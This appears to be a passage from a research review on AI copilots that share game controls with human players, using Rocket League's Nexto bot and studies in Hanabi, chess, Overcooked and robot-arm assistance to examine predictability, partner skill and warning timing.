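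The test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and players can communicate only through a limited number of hints about color or number. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with self-play agents trained separately. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32, or 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable.

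Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. This version of the self-play bot had scored 20.99 with separately trained copies, so a high score with unfamiliar programs did not guarantee one with people.

Nexto tends to start maneuvers that need its own steering. This habit is much like a private convention, and a pilot who takes over the stick is like someone joining Team A. But a good player could work out the reason for a flip, which isn't true of the choice between left and right, so conventions are only part of the problem.

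### People preferred a simpler card player

People might like playing with an Other-Play bot if Other-Play removes the worst private conventions. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the Other-Play bot with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. The study had 29 participants, 19 of whom rated themselves as experienced at Hanabi. They played a practice game and then three games with each bot, in varied order and without knowing which bot was which.

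The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but on average participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. They also thought it was the better player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference, and some participants found the learned bot undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

Four experienced players scored much better with the learned bot than with the rule-based SmartBot, but all four still preferred SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the learned bot and 35 with SmartBot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, reported that one participant called SmartBot "dumb but workable" and that another got a headache from the learned bot's play.

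Experienced players rated the learned bot lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. More experienced players also tended to score higher with SmartBot, but this link was weaker and not statistically significant with the learned bot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, and that an illegible partner makes that knowledge less useful. Other-Play also assumes that the partner has trained for zero-shot coordination, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterward.

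This experiment compared only two bots, so it could not show that people dislike learned partners in general. SmartBot also had the advantage of using common human conventions. A larger experiment by the same team, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 people each play with two of eight bots. Some learned bots got higher teamwork ratings than the rule-based ones. Their training method, off-belief learning, starts with an agent that looks for no hidden message in its partner's moves. Later versions learn to interpret more, each assuming that its partner plays like the version before.

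The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated a bot (0.20, excluding a bot that moved at random). The bot's score with unrelated bots had no significant correlation with ratings (0.05). Moves that looked senseless hurt ratings more. Participants could press a button whenever they found a move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the bot played a card, the bot had enough information to know that the card was unplayable.

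The researchers estimate that a bot's rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale if it discarded cards known to be playable one percentage point more often. That figure is an extrapolation, because no bot except the random one did this more than about 0.5% of the time when playing with other bots. But the general finding matters for Nexto, whose sound jumps for speed may look like blunders to a beginner. Siu and colleagues suggest training such moves out of an AI teammate or explaining them beforehand.

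### Chess engines built for a weak partner

Hanabi mainly tests shared conventions. Chess makes it easier to see what happens when a strong player leaves a weak one in a position the weak one can't handle. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had a strong and a weak chess engine share one side's moves. In their *tag team* games, a coin flip before each move decided which partner made it, and the partners could not consult.

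The weak partner was Maia, an engine that imitates people. The researchers mostly used a version that had learned from players at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. The usual strong partner was Leela, a superhuman engine trained by self-play. They then built three strong partners that took Maia's weaknesses into account:

- *Tree* searches ahead using Maia's own predictions and judgments of positions.
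- *Expector* considers who might make the next two moves, one for each side, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning.
- *Attuned* is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia shared a side.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this changes the choice of move. Suppose the engine can launch a complicated attack or make a simple advance, and a coin flip will decide which partner has to follow up:

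| Move | Chance of winning if the strong partner follows up | If the weak partner follows up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated attack | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Simple advance | 70% | 60% | 65% |

An engine that expects to make every move itself will attack. An engine that allows for its partner will choose the simple advance.

The researchers paired each new engine with Maia and played it against a team of Leela and Maia. They also played it against Leela in ordinary chess. The results show the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win:

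| Strong partner | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela on their own but made better partners for Maia. The last row shows that weakness alone didn't make them good partners, since a team of two Maias, which were as similar as partners can be, lost badly.

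Each of Expector's moves reduced the team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the Maia paired with Expector lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia paired with Leela. Relative to Leela's team, Expector's team gained about four times as much on the weak player's moves as it lost on the strong player's.

Some of this gain came from setting traps for the opposing team's Maia. A version of Expector that only set traps won 62.5% of the points, while one that only helped its partner won 57.0%. The single opponent in the Rocket League study had no weak partner to trap, so the 57.0% figure is the better guide to how much a considerate copilot could help.

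The researchers also tried *hand and brain* chess, in which the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. This resembles partitioned control, because neither partner can complete a move alone. Tree did best, with 60% of the points. In 60% of cases, it named a piece that Maia would have chosen anyway, and Maia made the move Tree intended, compared with 44% for Leela. Maia had to switch pieces and then made a different move from the one intended in 14% of cases with Tree, compared with 21% with Leela. Similarly, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often picks a weaker option that suits his partner better.

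P10's jump in Rocket League, which left him with a turn to finish, was a move of the kind these engines avoid.

All the weak partners were programs, and the benefit depended on knowing the partner. A version of Expector designed for a typical player of similar strength won a median of 53.3% of the points when partnered with models of 23 individual human players. The version designed for Maia won only 44% when partnered with a very different engine that was about as strong as Maia. Knowing a pilot's skill level may therefore not be enough to choose a suitable copilot.

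### Practicing with slow, imprecise partners

Unlike chess players, people who share control of a car have no time to think. Simmons and colleagues tested whether an agent could prepare for human partners by practicing with their simulated players, which have human-like delays and perception. In Lunar Lander, one partner fired the main engine and the other fired the side thrusters, so neither could land the craft alone or override the other.

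They first trained 45 of these constrained players, each with slightly different limits, to fly the whole craft. These players then stopped learning and took over the side thrusters, while a new agent learned to operate the main engine alongside them. The agent could see which side thruster its partner was firing, whereas Nexto could not see its pilot's inputs.

To check whether the simulated partners behaved like people, the researchers had 20 people from their department and its circle of colleagues fly ten times each. All were new to the game. They compared these flights with those of the constrained agents and of 45 agents without human limits, all flying alone:

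| Average | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The constrained agents were closer to people on 15 of 22 measures, including how long they held the side thrusters. But they were still busier than people, and they corrected a tilt in less than half the time (131 ms against 286 ms). They also differed less from one another than people did in how they used the main engine. The sample was small and informal, so it is better evidence that the limits made the agents more human-like than it is of how close they came to people.

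Simmons and colleagues compared their method with three others. Population-based training has an agent practice with a group of fellow learners, and fictitious co-play uses partners saved at different stages of training. In joint training, two agents learn together from the start. The researchers tested each kind of agent with new partners produced by all four methods. A higher return means a better landing:

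| How the agent trained | Return with new partners of the type it trained with | Return with the other three types |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The researchers' agent, which had trained with constrained partners, was the only one to do better with unfamiliar types of partner than with the type it had trained with. Constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so switching to any other type made its task easier, which makes the improvement less impressive. With the same unfamiliar partners, it scored 4.5 points lower than population-based training and 4.0 points higher than fictitious co-play, but neither difference was significant. Its 27.5-point lead over joint training was significant.

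So practicing with slow partners didn't make the agent worse with quick ones, but it didn't make it better than the strongest alternatives. It is still unknown whether it would work better with people. As of October 2026, the researchers were planning a trial in which 100 people would fly alone and with each of the four kinds of agent. The trial should also show whether tests that pair programs with each other can predict which partner suits people. The Hanabi results give some reason to doubt that they can.

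The method would be worth trying in Rocket League even before those results are in. A copilot that practiced with simulated pilots would learn how useful its jumps are when someone else is steering. Designers would need to widen the range of simulated delays to cover players with muscle weakness. They would also need to include simulated pilots who don't know advanced techniques, because a slow beginner needs different help from a slow expert.

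### Letting people set the partner's behavior

A designer can't anticipate every pilot, so another option is to let pilots adjust the copilot themselves. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs share a kitchen. An agent was trained with randomly varying rewards for putting onions in the pot, putting soup on a plate and delivering it. The agent could see the current rewards, so it learned to behave differently when they changed. A person could later set those values to adjust its behavior.

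In the first experiment, 59 people played with both the adjustable agent and an ordinary self-play agent. The adjustable agent's settings were neutral and hidden from the players. They delivered more dishes with it in four of the five kitchens and tended to prefer it there. Training with varied rewards had exposed it to more kinds of behavior, which is probably why it coped better with people.

In the second experiment, 116 people played under three conditions. They could choose the settings, see fixed settings that they couldn't change, or play without seeing any. The controls let them encourage, discourage or leave neutral two kinds of work: handling onions and serving dishes. After each round, they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves:

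| Rating | Visible but fixed | Chosen by the player |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the settings. A separate analysis looked only at rounds with visible settings and also considered how well the partner seemed to follow them. In that analysis, choosing the settings made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable but made no difference to its predictability. A copilot could therefore probably become easier to predict just by showing what it tends to do.

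People also cared about results. Each extra dish raised the enjoyment rating by 1.23 steps, nearly as much as having control did. But control could backfire, because when players had chosen the partner's settings, their ratings depended more on whether the partner followed them.

In three of the five kitchens, players most often encouraged one job and discouraged the other, even though other settings scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for predictability. But players may have chosen a clear division of labor simply because it was the easiest plan to think of. The study measured how predictable the partner felt to players, but did not ask them to predict its next action.

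The chefs had separate bodies, so one chef's surprising move did not throw the other off course, as it can in a shared car. Similar settings might still suit Rocket League. A pilot baffled by jumps could discourage the copilot from jumping to gain speed but still let it jump to reach high balls. Nexto has no such settings, and adding them this way would require retraining it.

### The case for a highly skilled copilot

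A stronger copilot can still be a better partner. Some of the Rocket League players preferred Nexto because it supported them more. In hand and brain chess, Maia won only 40% of the points when it chose all its moves alone against a team of Leela and Maia. Leela often named a piece that Maia then used badly, but its guidance still helped the team more than the confusion hurt it. One of the best-rated Hanabi bots of 2025 also had the highest self-play score of the bots tested with people.

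People can also learn to use a partner that is much better than they are. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of people and programs beat both the best people and the best programs. The human players reported finding things they did better than their program, even though it was superhuman overall. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cites former world champion Garry Kasparov's account that handling several engines well could make up for weaker play. But these players could see a program's suggestion before deciding whether to use it, whereas a Rocket League pilot learns about the copilot's jump when the car leaves the ground.

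The basis of such teamwork changed as chess engines grew much stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* distinguishes between a team that outperforms the person alone and one that also outperforms the machine alone. The first comparison is the one that matters for accessible gaming. Nexto would almost certainly win more matches without a novice sharing control, but seven of the study's participants could not have played at all without a copilot.

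Experience seems to have opposite effects in the two games. P2 and P5, who already knew Rocket League, adapted well to Nexto, while the experienced Hanabi players criticized the learned bot most harshly. This is likely because expert humans also make many of Nexto's moves, so a pilot who knows the game has seen them before. The learned Hanabi bot used private signals that no human player had taught or used, so its signals looked more wrong to people who knew the game well. Two Rocket League players are too few to confirm this explanation, but pairing Nexto with a larger group of experienced pilots would be an easy test.

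### When skill helps and when it hinders

A copilot's skill helps most when its actions work without the pilot doing anything new. For example, a well-timed jump can block a shot at the car's own goal if the car is already in line with it, and a boost can help if the pilot is already driving straight at the ball. In such cases, a stronger copilot should nearly always be better, even if the pilot doesn't understand its timing.

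Skill hinders when an action pays off only if the pilot responds in a way they don't know or can't manage. Suppose a half-flip would be worth 10 points if the pilot completed it and would cost 4 if they didn't, while a handbrake turn that the pilot can easily complete is worth 5. If p is the chance that the pilot completes the half-flip, the copilot should attempt it only when

10p − 4(1 − p) > 5, or p > 0.64

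Nexto in effect treats p as 1, but p was probably close to 0 for P10, who may never have turned a car in the air. The values are invented, but they show why the best copilot for one person can change. A pilot who practiced half-flips enough to succeed three times out of four would be better off with the copilot that used to hinder them.

Designers should therefore rank copilots by how well particular pilots play with them, and also ask the pilots which they prefer, since the Hanabi players often disliked the partner they scored best with. A bot's rank when playing alone can't be used to judge either. The chess engine Tree almost never beat Leela on its own, but it was the better partner for Maia.

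## Does it help if the copilot shows or says what it will do?

A pilot might cope better with a very skilled copilot if they knew what it was about to do. When people share controls, they learn some of this about each other by talking during play, but they agree on much of it before the game starts.

### How experienced pairs avoid surprises

Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues spoke to 14 people for *Shared Control for Game Accessibility*. Eight were pilots, five were copilots and six were accessibility experts, with several people having more than one role. Four gave individual interviews and the other ten joined small focus groups.

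Most pairs divided the controls strictly before playing and kept that division throughout. They gave the copilot whatever the pilot found hard to press and left the most important actions to the pilot. Some also kept related actions together, so that one person did all the moving. One woman gave a relative control of the camera. He would point it at an enemy, which also showed her where to attack, and leave the fighting to her. In some pairs, mostly families and children, both players used the same controls, which one expert said made it unclear who was doing what.

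Pairs also had to decide how freely the copilot could act. A copilot who doesn't know the game might press buttons only when told to, but most of the copilots acted on their own. A blind player said this independence made the help more effective and the game more immersive.

Three of the pilots and their regular copilots had worked out short commands, which the pilots found quicker and less tiring than full sentences. The blind player's copilot would call "clear left" or "swoop" to tell him what to do in a fight, and rarely had to take over the controls. A stranger couldn't have used those words with him. The player said that the first hours with a new copilot go into deciding how to play and communicate.

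The participants could only guess what playing with a software copilot would be like. Three of the experts worried that if a program misunderstood what the player wanted, its help would seem arbitrary. One asked how he would stop the program from using up all the ammunition if it fired for him. He and one of the pilots wanted precise rules about what the program could do. Six participants imagined a copilot that only followed instructions, but Ahmetovic and colleagues point out that nobody can dictate every movement in a fast game. They suggest combining instructions with automatic help. In a shooting game, for example, the player could tell the program when to change weapons, and the program could aim by itself.

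### What pilots and copilots talked about in Rocket League

Mascetti and colleagues found six kinds of talk in the matches with the human copilot. When they looked at what players wanted from a software copilot, they found only the four that bear directly on the game:

| Kind of talk | Example with the human copilot | Wanted from software? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Explaining overtime as a tied match was about to end | Yes |
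| Signaling | Warning that the ball was close to their own goal | Yes |
| Planning | Asking P1 whether to jump more or less often | Yes |
| Commanding | Telling P8 to accelerate | Yes |
| Motivating | Praising a save | No |
| Small talk | P6 comparing the game to wheelchair soccer | No |

Asking P1 the question took a few seconds and could have changed how the copilot played for the rest of the match, but Nexto had no way to ask it.

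Four players said that small talk helped them work with the copilot, but the researchers saw P1 and P6 play less precisely while chatting.

One player, P8, wanted arrows on the screen just before the copilot intervened. P12 thought spoken explanations would help her understand the copilot, though she didn't consider them essential. P3, P4 and P5 wanted to give it voice commands, and P5 added that it should understand synonyms. P10 suggested using spare buttons to switch between strategies the player had set up beforehand.

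Pilots learn about the copilot from arrows and explanations, and they use voice commands or strategy buttons to tell it what they want. Commands also prevent surprises, because a pilot who has just asked for a jump expects one. One press of the strategy button P10 suggested could change the copilot's behavior for minutes, but it would be less useful to someone who can't manage an extra button. Voice commands would exclude some players with speech difficulties.

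### Showing a robot's plan before it moves

Nobody in the Rocket League study tried these ideas, but Brooks and Szafir (2020) tested a similar display with a robot arm in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*. They had 27 people use a PlayStation controller to guide the arm to objects on a table. A program inferred which object the person wanted and blended its commands with theirs. Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset. Some people saw nothing of the program's plans, others saw a sphere around the inferred object, and the rest saw the sphere and copies of the robot's hand along its planned path.

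| Average result | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the movement with no input from the user | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Predictability, out of 5 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

People who saw the goal and the path let the program work alone for much more of the movement and found it more predictable. The sphere alone made no significant difference to either measure. Neither usability nor the number of failed grasps differed significantly between the groups. The display made people more willing to accept help, but there is no sign that it made them better at the task. Still, having to press less is useful to a player with muscle weakness. Brooks and Szafir also cite work by Zolotas and Demiris in which a headset display explaining a wheelchair's assistance did improve people's driving.

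The sphere may have failed because it gave people little new information. They already knew from the headset which object to pick up, so the sphere could only confirm that the program had predicted the right one. They still didn't know how the arm would get there. P10 similarly knew where the car was going but not what it would do next. A display of the goal alone would have helped P12 more, because she didn't know where her copilot was heading.

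The experiment had only about nine people per group, and they reported how predictable the robot was but didn't have to predict what it would do. No group saw only the path. People also have much more time to study a display while a robot arm reaches across a table than while a car chases a ball.

People can use a machine's signals in a faster task, at least when the signals tell them what to do. In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used a joystick to balance a simulated pendulum that kept toppling over. By the paper's equation, a small lean from a standstill doubles in about 0.4 seconds if nobody corrects it. AI assistants suggested corrections when they predicted a loss of control, and some of the assistants improved people's balance. Those trained by reinforcement learning helped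 more, but people trusted and liked them less, much as Hanabi players preferred the simpler bot.

Those cues told people how to move the joystick. A warning from a copilot is harder to use, because the pilot has to work out what the copilot's action means for their own steering. The pilot can also misread the cue. In Cimolino and colleagues' fighting game, half of the players thought their own character's thought bubble showed the opponent's plans.

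Ahmetovic and colleagues also suggest sounds, lights and vibration. Vibration would suit a pilot who is watching the ball, but they did not test it, and Brooks and Szafir left touch feedback for future work.

### Game partners that talk

Large language models could in principle supply all four kinds of talk that the Rocket League players wanted. In *LeagueBot*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2026) gave novice players of the team battle game League of Legends a voice assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant could read the match state and give advice, but it did not control anything in the game.

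The first version spoke whenever the player had been silent for a while. In a trial with six people, this startled players during fights, so the researchers made it speak only when spoken to. They also made it give its main recommendation first, because players didn't have time to listen to a list of items before hearing which one to buy.

Thirty-three novices then played one match with the assistant and one without. They found the match with it less mentally demanding (4.58 against 5.26 on the questionnaire) and felt less tense (3.61 against 4.08). They won 47% of the matches with it and 56% without, which is not a significant difference. The experiment suggests that instructing, one of the four kinds of talk, makes players more comfortable. But this assistant waited for questions, so the experiment didn't test warnings. The early version's interruptions aren't good evidence against warnings,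 because silence triggered them, and players tend to be silent when they are busy.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested communication between partners who had to act at the same time. In a version of Overcooked, 68 people each made burgers with an agent that used GPT-4o mini. Depending on the group, both partners, only one or neither could send messages. People clicked buttons such as "We need beef", and the agent could write messages of up to ten words.

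Teams scored lower with two-way messages than under the other conditions. Most people found talking a burden and often ignored the messages. They understood the agent mainly by watching what it did. Letting the agent infer its partner's intentions did not significantly change the scores, but people felt that they understood it better and that it understood them.

Clicking a message takes time away from cooking, so speech might have done less harm. A partner's behavior is also harder to read in a shared car than in a kitchen with two chefs, so words may be more useful in the car, even though the pilot has less attention to spare for them.

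### Why talking partners are slow

A language model takes time to produce an answer. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models playing Overcooked alone, in a game that didn't pause while they produced an answer. Small models answered quickly but chose poor actions. Models that reasoned at length chose too slowly and lost points for missed orders. All of them did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

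The researchers combined rules with a language model. The rules keep the chef moving while the model infers what the partner is doing, and the model revises the rules when it finishes. This combination worked better with human partners than other language-model agents did. In the 2024 version, the model could attach a condition to an instruction for the program to check before acting, so the program would ignore a late order to put out a fire if the fire was already out. A copilot's warnings would need a similar check, since a late "jumping now" is worse than no warning.

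Newer models haven't removed the delay. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in a shooting game with and without real-time limits. The limits lowered every model's average score, and scores fell most in the cooperative level. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), agents that operated a computer could succeed as often as people in a cooperative card game based on timing, but they took much longer. Some text-only models were faster and more successful than people were in their most efficient games. Those models could evidently coordinate well enough, but they played in simulated time, which didn't include the time they spent thinking. In a real match, that time would count.

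### How early does a warning have to come?

A warning helps only if the pilot can notice it, understand it and respond before the copilot acts. The notice needed is therefore

notice = time to deliver the message + time to understand it + time to respond

Take the 250 ms that a pilot might need to respond to an unexpected boost, and allow another 250 ms to work out what a familiar signal means for the steering. Speech adds the time it takes to say the words, at about two and a half words a second:

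| Warning | Delivery | Understanding and response | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar arrow | Almost none | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One word | 0.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| A ten-word sentence | 4 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

These figures are rough, and a player with muscle weakness may need longer. If a language model has to compose the sentence first, that adds more time.

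Nexto acts as soon as it chooses an action. Even if it showed an arrow and held the jump until its next decision, the pilot would get less than a tenth of a second's notice. The car would be in the air about 0.4 seconds before the pilot could respond. The arrow would come too late to work as a warning, but it could still show who had caused the jump, like the light on the kart in Mario Kart.

The copilot could wait the full half second before jumping, but it would then miss many of the balls it was jumping for.

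The copilot could also try to predict its own jumps. But the pilot might steer differently after seeing the arrow, and then the jump might no longer make sense. If the copilot warned of every jump but only 70% of its warnings came true, it would give about 103 warnings for the 72 jumps in P1's match, or one every three seconds, and about 31 would be false.

Even perfect warnings would take up a lot of attention. At half a second each, 72 arrows would occupy the pilot for 36 seconds of a five-minute match. Spoken words would take more than a minute. People also respond more slowly to the second of two signals that come close together, so a warning that arrives just as the ball bounces could delay the pilot's response to the ball.

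### Single actions and strategies

On a trip to a charging pad, by contrast, the pilot can have time to act on a marker. If the pad is 30 meters away and the car is moving at 15 meters a second, the trip takes two seconds. A marker that appears on the pad as the car begins to turn leaves the pilot a second and a half to act. P12 could have used that time to stop boosting.

| What the copilot does | Notice it could give | How it could tell the pilot |
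|---|---|---|
| Jumps for a bouncing ball or a save | Less than 0.1 seconds | Only through a rule that the pilot already knows |
| Flips to gain a little speed | About 0.5 seconds, if it waits | An arrow, or a rule |
| Turns towards a charging pad | 1 to 3 seconds | A marker on the pad and a line showing the route |
| Boosts at kick-off | Several seconds | One word, or an agreement for the whole match |
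| Stays back to defend | Much longer | A sentence before play starts or after a goal |

So a copilot can announce a single action if the action takes a second or more or can safely wait. It can announce split-second actions only as part of a strategy, as the experienced pairs did. "I'll jump whenever the ball is above us and close" takes about four seconds to say, but the copilot needs to say it only once. After that, the pilot can tell when the copilot will jump by watching the ball, and sees this cue as the copilot acts or slightly earlier.

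Nexto would have trouble giving that kind of notice, because it never commits to a strategy. A copilot with a separate, slower layer for strategy, like the one in the cooking experiments, could tell the pilot whether that layer had chosen to fetch fuel or stay back, while a fast layer chose the button presses. The language model's delay would matter much less, because hearing about a 20-second strategy two seconds late is still useful.

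A rule also has to be accurate, because telling the pilot that the copilot jumps for high balls would make things worse if it mostly jumped for speed. That rule wouldn't help when the ball is off the screen, either. Researchers could test a few one-sentence rules against the recordings and button logs from the Rocket League study by counting how many of Nexto's jumps each one predicts. If two or three rules predicted most of the jumps, a short briefing before the match might prevent much of the confusion. If they predicted only a few, the copilot's jumping would have to change so that people could describe it.
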